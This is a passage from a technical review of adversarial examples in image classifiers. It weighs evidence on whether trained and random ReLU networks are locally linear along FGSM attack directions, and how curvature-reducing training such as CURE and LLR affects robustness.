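- The **mesoscopic** scale covers distances far below √d, including those at which the nearest adversarial examples usually lie. The step of length 3 belongs here. It crosses about a thousand switches, and yet the gradient changes by only about a seventh of its length.
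- At the **macroscopic** scale the change is comparable with the input itself, which means 100 or so in the example. Networks can be highly nonlinear over such distances.

For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues define "microscopic" more loosely, as any distance that shrinks towards zero as d grows. Both definitions concern how distances change as d increases, so no exact number separates one scale from the next in a given network.

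A sign step of 8/255 on a photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of about one half is roughly 6% as long as the image, which is plausibly mesoscopic. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, whose root-mean-square pixel value is only about a third. Their step was therefore about three quarters as long as the image, too long for a proof of linearity at the mesoscopic scale to explain why it worked.

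### More layers and wider networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The proof writes the change in the gradient as a sum with one term for each layer whose units may switch. The narrowest layer before a given point controls how large these terms can be, because the effect of any change to the input must pass through it. As the layers widen, the gradient's total change tends to zero while its length stays above a constant. One step then flips the output's sign and leaves the output at least as far from zero as before.

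The number of layers has to stay fixed as d grows. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers, all of a suitable large width, is nearly constant with probability at least 0.9. Inputs of equal length become more alike as they pass through the layers, until their outputs all have the same sign and no adversarial example exists. For d = 10,000 the theorem would require a trillion layers, so it isn't a practical defence.

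These results also restrict how wide the network can be. Bubeck and colleagues needed the width k to grow more slowly than exponentially in the input dimension d, and left wider networks as an open problem. Montanari and Wu (2023) removed this restriction in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*. They found the restriction puzzling because extremely wide random networks approach a Gaussian process, which is well understood, and there was no obvious reason for them to be more robust than merely wide ones.

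Montanari and Wu did this by proving only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is the only direction the attack uses, whereas earlier proofs show that it is nearly linear in every direction around x. The gradient depends on the weights, which makes the proof difficult. But it depends on them partly through the numbers w·x, where w is a unit's weight vector, and once these numbers are known, the rest of each weight vector is still random and independent of them. Montanari and Wu use this to work out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step.

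Their formula for the limit of many inputs and units also gives the chance that a step of a given length flips the output. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the chance is 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for length 2, and 99.7% for length 3. The chances are exactly the same for a random linear function.

Montanari and Wu also qualify the result on very deep networks. If a network gives each sign to a substantial share of inputs, rather than the same sign to all of them, high-dimensional geometry guarantees that most inputs lie close to the boundary, so adversarial examples must exist. But random networks become rougher as depth increases, and they expect a single gradient step to have more trouble finding these examples as a result.

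The most recent papers cover convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth have adversarial examples, with no upper limit on width. The proof uses rotations of the input instead of linearity. Rotating the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new weights, and in high dimensions a small rotation is enough to move almost any input to one where the network's output has the opposite sign. The proof doesn't give a method for finding the perturbation.

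In 2026, Daniely and Mehalel proved that one gradient step of constant length flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. Their proof requires a smooth activation, but they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs.

| Work | Network | Activation | Width condition | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow, or many small steps |
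| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, well below exp(d^0.24) and at least of order log⁶ d | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth | ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, fixed depth | Almost any | Widths grow with d, with no upper limit | One step |
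| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Smooth | Number of channels can't grow much between layers | One step |

For an input of length √d, all these attacks need a distance that is constant or grows very slowly with d.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe what happens as networks grow, and their constants are far too large for real networks. In the smooth case, the proof by Bubeck and colleagues prescribes a step of length 55 or more for a failure probability of 5%, which is over half the length of the input when d = 10,000. For wide ReLU networks, their bound on the change in the gradient falls below the gradient's length only once d passes roughly 10²⁰. The proof for many layers is looser still, requiring the width of the narrowest layer to exceed a logarithm raised to a power equal to 240 times the number of hidden layers.

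Experiments suggest that this looseness comes from the proofs rather than the networks. Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random ReLU networks of each size and tried 100 random inputs on each. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the output for every input once d and k both exceeded 50, and the average multiplier needed stayed about the same as the networks grew. A single step also worked on every input for networks with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper ones had to be larger.

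All the one-step theorems measure the step by its Euclidean length, whereas FGSM changes every input value by the same amount. The results that establish linearity in every direction carry over to FGSM fairly easily. A random network's gradient has roughly Gaussian entries, so a sign step achieves about 80% of the first-order effect of a gradient step of equal length. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.04, the sign step has length 4 and should change the output of the ReLU network above by about 2.3, over three times the output's typical size. Montanari and Wu's proof doesn't carry over in this way, because it establishes linearity in only one direction and the sign step goes in a different one.

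Random weights are the most serious restriction. Each theorem fixes the input before drawing the weights, so the weights contain no information about it. Training removes that independence by adjusting the weights to the data. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can make networks somewhat resistant to one-step attacks, and that no theory yet explains how such networks behave.

### Trained two-layer networks

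The theorems extend to some trained networks, mostly those that keep much of their initial randomness. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. In "lazy" training, the network is so wide that it can fit the data while each unit's weights move by no more than a constant divided by √m. This movement is tiny compared with the initial weight vectors, which have length √d.

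Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient step flips the output of such a network. Their inputs have length 1, and the step has length of order 1/√d, the same proportion of the input's length as in the random case. With high probability, the guarantee holds simultaneously for all networks within the permitted distance of the starting weights, and an attacker using steps of this size can cause errors on at least 90% of inputs to any of them. This includes networks trained adversarially, if their weights stay within that distance.

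The theorem requires a width between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant were 1, no width would qualify until d reached about 3 million. The accompanying experiments are more informative about ordinary sizes. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack dropped sharply at budgets of around 1/√d, as the theory predicts. This accuracy rose when they let the weights move further from their starting point, which suggests that the theorem describes a weakness of lazy training in particular.

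Melamed and colleagues let the first layer's weights move any distance but assume that all training inputs lie in a linear subspace, as they would if some pixels were black in every image. Gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to the first layer's weight vectors, so the components of those vectors perpendicular to the subspace keep their random initial values. They prove that the perpendicular component of the gradient with respect to the input stays nearly constant at the mesoscopic scale. Their proof assumes one hidden layer and a smooth activation whose slope never falls below a positive minimum.

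*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) showed that adversarial perturbations exist in those directions, about which the network has learned nothing. The theorem does not establish whether the network is nearly linear in the directions in which training has changed its behavior.

Montanari and Wu also describe a 2022 paper by Vardi and colleagues that does not assume small weight changes. It covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer that end up classifying their whole training set correctly. Such networks are not robust if the number of training examples is small compared with √d, which for d = 10,000 means far fewer than 100 examples.

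For deeper trained networks, the evidence is experimental. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. This agrees with the predicted distance, but the attack took many steps, so it doesn't show that the networks were linear over that distance.

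Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Melamed and colleagues report that a linear approximation predicts trained networks' outputs well near data points, and they base an attack, MALT, on that observation. They also accept that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at the mesoscopic scale, since attacks with many steps succeed more often than attacks with one.

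## The argument that networks are not linear in the direction of attack

Theorems about random weights do not establish how trained networks behave. Some researchers suspect that trained networks are sharply nonlinear in the very directions where an attack relies on linearity, a suspicion older than FGSM. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and described a network's output as "a highly nonlinear function of its input".

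### The pocket hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They used an optimiser that recomputes the gradient many times, and found a barely visible change for every image they tried. On one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the optimised changes had an average root-mean-square size of 0.058, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and caused an error on every training image, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors.

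They proposed that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, and compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as you like. Similarly, a test set might contain no adversarial examples even though every image in it has one nearby.

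If networks behaved like this, their answers would flip back and forth over tiny distances, and one gradient could not guide a full-sized step. But some of the 2013 results fit the hypothesis badly. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked classifiers with no hidden layers. These have exactly linear logits, so they have no pockets. The least regularised of them was fooled by changes of only 0.062, about the same as for the two deeper networks (0.058 and 0.065). In another test, they lengthened changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping the same direction. All three networks in that test still misclassified every example built for them. If the pockets were small, steps that overshot so far should often have passed through them.

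### Why many inputs alone do not make a classifier vulnerable

Tanay and Griffin found the pocket hypothesis incomplete because nobody had explained how training would create the pockets. They also rejected the linear explanation that replaced it. They first disputed its claim that vulnerability grows with the number of inputs. A larger image increases the shift εmn that an attacker can cause, but it also increases the score w·x that the attacker has to overcome. If both grow in proportion to n, the attack gets no easier.

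To check this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, giving 51 times as many inputs. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a gap as possible, had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they had to move the small images a Euclidean distance of 4.6 and the large ones a distance of 31. Both distances correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel.

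Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained neural networks on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. The two results are compatible. If enlarging an image copies each pixel k times, a linear classifier can keep its old scores by dividing every weight by k, which leaves εmn unchanged. Standard initialisation divides a network's weights only by √k, so the attack's effect grows by a factor of √k.

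Tanay and Griffin's counterexample is a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. Its images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey. To make the classifier as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one, the attacker has to turn the right half from black to white, and the image then belongs to the other class.

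The counterexample is artificial, as Tanay and Griffin admit, but it shows that linearity and high dimension are not enough to predict which classifiers are vulnerable. They also point out that attacks on linear models and on deep networks look different. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 against logistic regression on MNIST, and the perturbation roughly resembled the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. Their best-known attack on a deep ImageNet network used ε = 0.007, and its perturbation looked like noise.

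### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can depend strongly on a direction in which the data barely vary without changing its answers on real images. Its decision boundary then lies very close to the data.

Suppose the first input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second input is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ makes no mistakes, and an attacker has to change x₁ by 1 to reach the boundary. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 99x₂ gives the same answers on all real data, but an attacker can reach its boundary by changing x₂ by only about 0.01.

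Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the deviation angle δ, the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. If the boundary passes through the midpoint of that line and each mean is a distance D from the midpoint, each mean is D·cos δ from the boundary. In the example, the second classifier has δ = 89.4°, so the distance is about D/100. (A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), has this backwards when it reports that smaller perturbations suffice as the tilt decreases.)

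The data can vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs.

Overfitting can produce a strong tilt. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise, a regularised SVM did not fit most of the corrupted images and had a deviation angle of about 3°. An unregularised SVM fitted all of them and had an angle of 87°. Barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it, much like those that fool deep networks. On MNIST, weakening the regularisation raised the angle from about 4° to 83°. In an extreme case, they first rescaled the data to have the same variance in every direction. The resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, but a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ fooled it.

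All of these classifiers are linear, so the gradient predicts exactly how much a step will change their scores. Boundary tilting is therefore a different explanation of why classifiers are vulnerable, and it doesn't contradict FGSM's assumption of local linearity. In Tanay and Griffin's account, the boundary must tilt and lie close to the data, but it doesn't need to curve. They only conjecture that overfitting produces a nonlinear equivalent of this tilt in deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) adds the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt.

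### How ExactLine splits a line into affine pieces

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists "too nonlinear" and "too linear" among the proposed explanations of adversarial examples, and states that none is both simple and experimentally testable. But Sotoudeh and Thakur had already tested one version of the linear explanation directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where a ReLU network's output bends.

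They illustrate it with a tiny network that takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns a loan-approval score and an additional premium:

score = max(0, −1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)

premium = max(0, 2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

Someone who earns $30,000 at the age of 20 expects to earn $50,000 at 30, with steady rises in between. Over those ten years, the number inside the score's ReLU goes from −1 to 2 at a constant rate, and the number inside the premium's ReLU goes from 4 to −2, also at a constant rate. The first crosses zero a third of the way through, at 23 years and 4 months, and the second two thirds of the way through, at 26 years and 8 months. The line therefore has three affine pieces. The score is zero on the first piece, the premium is zero on the last, and both are positive in between.

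In general, if a ReLU's input is q at the start of the line and r at the end, and q and r have opposite signs, the unit switches at a fraction q/(q − r) of the way along. For a deeper network, ExactLine first splits the line at the switches in the first layer. That layer maps each piece to another straight line, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation on each piece for the next layer.

A line through the input space could in principle cross an enormous number of linear pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) gives an upper bound, found by adding one to the width of each hidden layer and multiplying the results. For three layers of 64 units, the bound is 65³, or 274,625. In practice most units never switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's program often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural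 Networks* (2019) thought the algorithm too straightforward to be a substantial theoretical contribution, but that doesn't make it less useful for measurement.

Sampling points along the line can miss short pieces. In a network that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that evenly spaced samples had missed.

### Attack lines and random lines

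Sotoudeh and Thakur interpreted the linear explanation as assuming that an image and its FGSM example lie on the same affine piece. They applied ExactLine to lines between test images and their FGSM examples, using pairs that the network classified differently, and then to lines of the same length in random directions. They measured density, the number of pieces divided by the length of the line.

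A 3% FGSM step caused a normally trained network to misclassify one CIFAR-10 image of a bird as a cat. The network had 213 linear pieces per unit length along that step and 129 along a random step. If the 3% is a fraction of the pixel range and length is Euclidean, the FGSM step was about 1.7 units long and crossed roughly 350 pieces.

The table gives the median ratios for three kinds of training, with the range of the middle half of the results in brackets. PGD here means adversarial training with many-step attacks. DiffAI trains a network using guaranteed bounds on its output over a whole region around each image.

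| Dataset | Training | Density on FGSM lines ÷ density on random lines | Normal network's density ÷ this network's, FGSM lines | Normal network's density ÷ this network's, random lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | | |
| MNIST | DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) | 2.50 (1.67–3.00) |
| MNIST | PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) | 0.80 (0.62–1.00) |
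| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) | | |
| CIFAR-10 | DiffAI | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) | 3.43 (2.78–4.42) |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) | 1.51 (1.21–1.80) |

On CIFAR-10, FGSM lines had clearly more pieces than random lines, however the network was trained. On MNIST the difference was smaller, and it disappeared for the DiffAI network. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that attack directions are unusually nonlinear. But we should expect some extra pieces even if the bends between them are slight. A step that changes the network's output efficiently will probably also move the inputs of many ReLUs further than random noise does, so more of them will switch.

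They also report that robustly trained networks have up to five times fewer pieces. That is the upper end of the DiffAI results on CIFAR-10, where the median factor was about 3.4. PGD training had a much weaker effect there, and on MNIST the PGD-trained network had more pieces than the normal one, by about 14% on FGSM lines and 25% on random lines. The data therefore don't support a general rule that robust training reduces the number of pieces.

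Even where robustness and fewer pieces go together, we don't know which causes the other. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave the question open, and another NeurIPS reviewer raised it. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) mentions an experiment in which the number of pieces dropped suddenly late in training just as robustness improved, but this is also only a correlation.

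### The average gradient error

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that FGSM would still work across several affine pieces if the gradient stayed reasonably constant from one piece to the next. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient on each piece along the attack line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error over all tested images was above 250%.

If this error is the length of the difference between the two gradients divided by the length of the original one, reversing the gradient without changing its length would give an error of only 200%. An error of 250% would mean that the later gradient is at least 1.5 times as long as the original.

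This is the most serious result against the linear view, but it is only an average. If the gradient is that of the loss, which FGSM uses, a few very confident predictions could account for the result. In the earlier two-class example, where the logits are perfectly linear but the loss gradient grows about 400-fold, the average error is around 20,000%. One such image among fifty would push the overall average above 250% even if the gradient never changed on the other forty-nine. A median, or separate figures for the logits and the loss, would be much more informative.

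### How the linear side can reply

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument does not require the image and its FGSM example to lie on the same affine piece, and the logits in their plot of a handwritten 4 were only piecewise linear. Crossing 350 pieces can also leave the slope almost constant. Suppose each of the 350 crossings changes the slope by 1% of its starting value. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel and add up to about 19%. If they all reduce the slope, they add up to 350% and reverse it long before the end of the path. In the random two-layer network of the previous section, a step crossed about a thousand switches while the gradient changed by only a seventh.

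Experiments on trained networks give this reply some support. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) point out that neighbouring pieces of a large network can compute nearly the same affine function. They trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, then measured the logits along paths between training images. The number of pieces kept rising with width. The logits' deviation from a straight line between the two ends of the path rose at first, but fell once the networks were large enough to fit all the training labels. Counting pieces would therefore rank the widest networks as the most nonlinear, even though their logits deviated less from a straight line than those of some narrower networks. However, the paths did not follow attack directions, and a straight line between the two ends of a path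 need not match the gradient at its start.

An experiment on a different problem in Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper provides similar evidence. They computed the average gradient along lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test images. The lines crossed an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces in three networks. About 137, 150 and 269 evenly spaced gradients, or one for every 19 to 52 pieces, were enough to get within 5% of the exact answer, leaving out cases that needed more than 1,000. That suggests that neighbouring gradients are similar or that their differences average out. But FGSM uses only one gradient, and although its steps are much shorter than these lines, the result gives no reason to think that one would be enough.

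The loss can also keep rising after the gradient has turned a long way, because only the part of the gradient that lies along the step affects the loss. Suppose all entries of the initial gradient have the same size, so that the FGSM step runs parallel to it. Suppose also that, further along the step, the gradient keeps half of its original component in that direction and gains a perpendicular component 2.5 times as long as the original gradient. The gradient has then turned by 79° and the error is 255%, but the loss is still rising, at half the predicted rate.

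Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiment refutes the literal meaning of "approximately linear" for the networks they tested, because FGSM steps cross many affine pieces. It also gives evidence against a steady gradient, though the 250% average leaves it unclear how often the gradient changes that much. It doesn't refute the weakest of the three meanings, that the loss is higher after the step than before it. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines on which FGSM had changed the network's answer, so the loss almost certainly rose on most of them. Because of this selection, their results can't be used to estimate how often an FGSM step fails to raise the loss.

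### Larger networks and transformers

ExactLine took over an hour on large ImageNet networks in 2019, mainly because of layers that keep only the largest value in each small window of the image. Gamba and colleagues counted pieces in ResNets with a faster numerical method that moves from one boundary to the next and can miss only extremely short pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* counts pieces exactly, but only along random lines in networks with 160 to 384 hidden units. Its results don't show whether attack directions in larger networks have more pieces than other directions.

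Affine pieces can't be counted in a standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, because it weights its inputs with a softmax and often uses smooth activation functions, which make its output curve continuously. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggested extending ExactLine to smooth activations such as tanh by enclosing the curve between linear bounds. For an attack on a transformer's continuous inputs, a more direct test is to measure how much the gradient changes along the step and whether the loss goes up.

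## The argument that training decides how linear a network is

Training can change a network's linearisation error by a factor of about a hundred without changing the architecture. This is the main evidence for a third view of FGSM's assumption, that whether a network is locally linear depends on the particular trained model and on ε, so there is no general answer for deep networks.

### The largest linearisation error

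Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure local linearity by the largest linearisation error within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|, over all δ with entries between −ε and +ε

A larger budget can only increase γ, so a network may be close to linear at 2/255 and far from it at 8/255.

The change in loss is the first-order term g·δ plus the linearisation error, and the error is at most γ in either direction. Therefore

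|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ ≤ ε‖g‖₁ + γ

This result has useful consequences for FGSM, although its proof takes only one line and a reviewer called it trivial in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). An ascent step raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no perturbation within the budget can raise it by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so FGSM comes within 2γ of the strongest possible attack. A better attacker can gain at most another 0.2 in loss if γ is 0.1, but the guarantee is too loose to be useful if γ is 10.

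A small γ doesn't guarantee a correct answer unless L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ stays below log 2, or about 0.69. FGSM can still work when γ is large, as it did in the earlier two-class example with linear logits, where γ was at least 5.97.

In practice, nobody can compute γ exactly for a deep network. Qin and colleagues search for the worst δ with 50 steps of PGD, which may miss it, so their values are only lower bounds on γ and can't certify that an image is safe. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead derives provable upper bounds on curvature and gives certified safe distances for a six-layer network.

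### Curvature along the attack direction

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply the finite-difference measure described earlier to the attack direction. If z is the unit vector in the direction sign(g), the curvature is roughly

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖ / h

This number is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the loss curves up or down. To get the full curvature, they use similar gradient differences to estimate every eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix, one for each input value.

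If the curvature is at most ν in every direction everywhere within the perturbation budget, γ is at most νnε²/2. This bound is about 1.5ν for a CIFAR-10 image with pixels from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255.

### What adversarial training does to linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a normally trained ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary. They averaged the curvature profile over 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and these fell sharply after fine-tuning. Consistent with this small number of large eigenvalues, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) found that decision boundaries near the data are flat in most directions.

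The lower curvature made FGSM a much better guide to the network's robustness, because its single step now did nearly as much damage as 20 steps of PGD. At a budget of 4 levels, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network was much harder to fool, keeping 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

The fine-tuning has to use strong enough attacks. Qin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times, changing only the number of PGD steps in the training attack. They measured γ on training images at ε = 8/255, then tested the networks with an attack that tries every wrong class in turn.

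| PGD steps in training | Approximate size of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The change between two and four steps is abrupt, and further steps add almost nothing. Adversarial training with weak attacks left the loss extremely nonlinear. This failure is related to catastrophic overfitting, which the next section discusses.

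These results don't show that linearity causes robustness, because a network whose loss stays low throughout the budget and whose gradient is small will have a small γ whatever made it robust.

### Training for flatness directly

To test the causal claim, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without training them on adversarial examples. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

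‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

They fine-tuned normal networks with CURE for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8 levels rose from 0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a Wide ResNet. Adversarial training reached 43.7% on the ResNet-18 and 45.8% on the Wide ResNet. The paper describes the two methods as comparable, which overstates CURE's result on the ResNet-18, where it was 7.4 points lower. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CURE raised accuracy under attack from 0.9% to 28.4%, against a reported 33% for adversarial training.

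It isn't clear how far from each image CURE flattened the loss. The final h was a Euclidean distance of 1.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that moves each pixel by about 7 levels, nearly the whole attack budget. But the paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 255, and on that scale each pixel would move by less than a thirtieth of a level.

Qin and colleagues penalise the linearisation error itself. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) minimises

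L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ|

where δ is the perturbation with the largest linearisation error and the constants λ and μ set the strength of each penalty. They replaced ReLUs with softplus units, which are smooth. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the LLR network kept 52.81% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for CURE with the same architecture and activation. The activation matters here, since adversarial training with ReLUs reached only 46.89%. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise reports that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training makes a network less robust on new images.

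Against a weaker 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network was more accurate than the LLR network, at 57.94% to 56.44%. Under the strongest attack, its accuracy fell by 8 points, while the LLR network's fell by less than 4. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves some gradient masking. But the strongest attack also uses a different loss and more target classes, so nonlinearity may not explain the whole difference.

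LLR did best on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, where it kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its search for δ took 2 steps instead of 30, which cut training from 36 hours to 7. At ε = 16/255, both networks kept about 6% accuracy under attack, but LLR's clean accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

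A network can appear robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the CURE Wide ResNet with other attacks. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Its accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) independently tested defended models with AutoAttack. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, and a random search without gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four fools the model. Of the 49 non-random defended models they tested, 48 were less accurate under attack than their developers had reported, 8 of them by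 more than 30 percentage points.

| CIFAR-10 model, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| CURE, Wide ResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

LLR was the only exception. CURE lost slightly under 3 points, about the same as adversarial training. The robustness gained from training for flatness was therefore mostly real.

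### Cheaper penalties

Finding γ during training requires a search for every batch of images. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds the linearisation error as a penalty in single-step adversarial training, to stop it from collapsing. A 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues, ELLE, doesn't need the input gradient at all. As *SORA* (2026) describes it, ELLE picks two random points u and v within the budget and a random point w a fraction α of the way from u to v. It then penalises the square of

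L(w) − (1 − α)L(u) − αL(v)

This is zero if the loss is linear between u and v. If the loss has constant curvature b along a segment of length d, the difference is −bα(1 − α)d²/2, so the penalty grows with the curvature. Computing the penalty takes only three evaluations of the loss, but a random segment may not point in the attack direction, where the curvature tends to be high.

### Why a flat loss can protect a network

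Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made networks more robust by making them more linear. Both can be right, because the 2014 argument is about the logits, whereas the regularisers that make networks more linear act on the loss.

Cross-entropy is never negative. A full opposite step changes the loss by −ε‖g‖₁, give or take γ, and the result can't be below zero. So

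ε‖g‖₁ ≤ L(x) + γ

A loss that is low at the image and nearly linear across the whole budget can't also be steep. Combining this with the earlier bound gives, for every perturbation in the budget,

L(x + δ) ≤ 2L(x) + 2γ

With a clean loss of 0.1 and a γ of 0.1, for example, no attack can raise the loss above 0.4, so the network's prediction stays correct. Logits, unlike the loss, have no lower bound, so they can be exactly linear and arbitrarily steep, as in the softmax regression that FGSM defeated.

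Qin and colleagues prove a related bound for cross-entropy, which limits the first-order term by the square root of 2(γ + e)/p, where p is the probability of the true class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation. They conclude that penalising γ should be enough without the slope term μ|g·δ|. On CIFAR-10, penalising γ alone was nearly enough, with 49.38% accuracy under the strongest attack compared with 51.13% for the full penalty. On ImageNet, removing the slope term cut accuracy from 47.0% to 41.3%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was only about 72%, so many images probably had a high clean loss, which leaves room for a steep slope.

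### Flat but vulnerable

Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies an image with a clean loss of 0.5. Its loss is exactly linear across the budget, so γ is zero and the attacker's linear prediction is perfect. With ε‖g‖₁ = 0.4, FGSM raises the loss to 0.9, which is above log 2, so the network misclassifies the image.

Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, derive the general condition under which an attack can't change the answer given by a two-class score f that is exactly linear near x. One gradient step is then the best attack of Euclidean length ε, and it fails if |f(x)| > ε‖∇f(x)‖. They argue that assuming linearity is reasonable for ReLU networks, because the places where flat pieces of the decision boundary meet have zero volume. But the assumption requires inputs to be at least 2ε from those places, and the region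 within that distance does have volume, so measurements are needed to tell whether real data avoid it.

Slope also matters in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' own theorem, which uses a quadratic model of the loss. Let c be the extra loss needed for an error, and suppose that the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature ν, with ν positive. The shortest successful perturbation then has length

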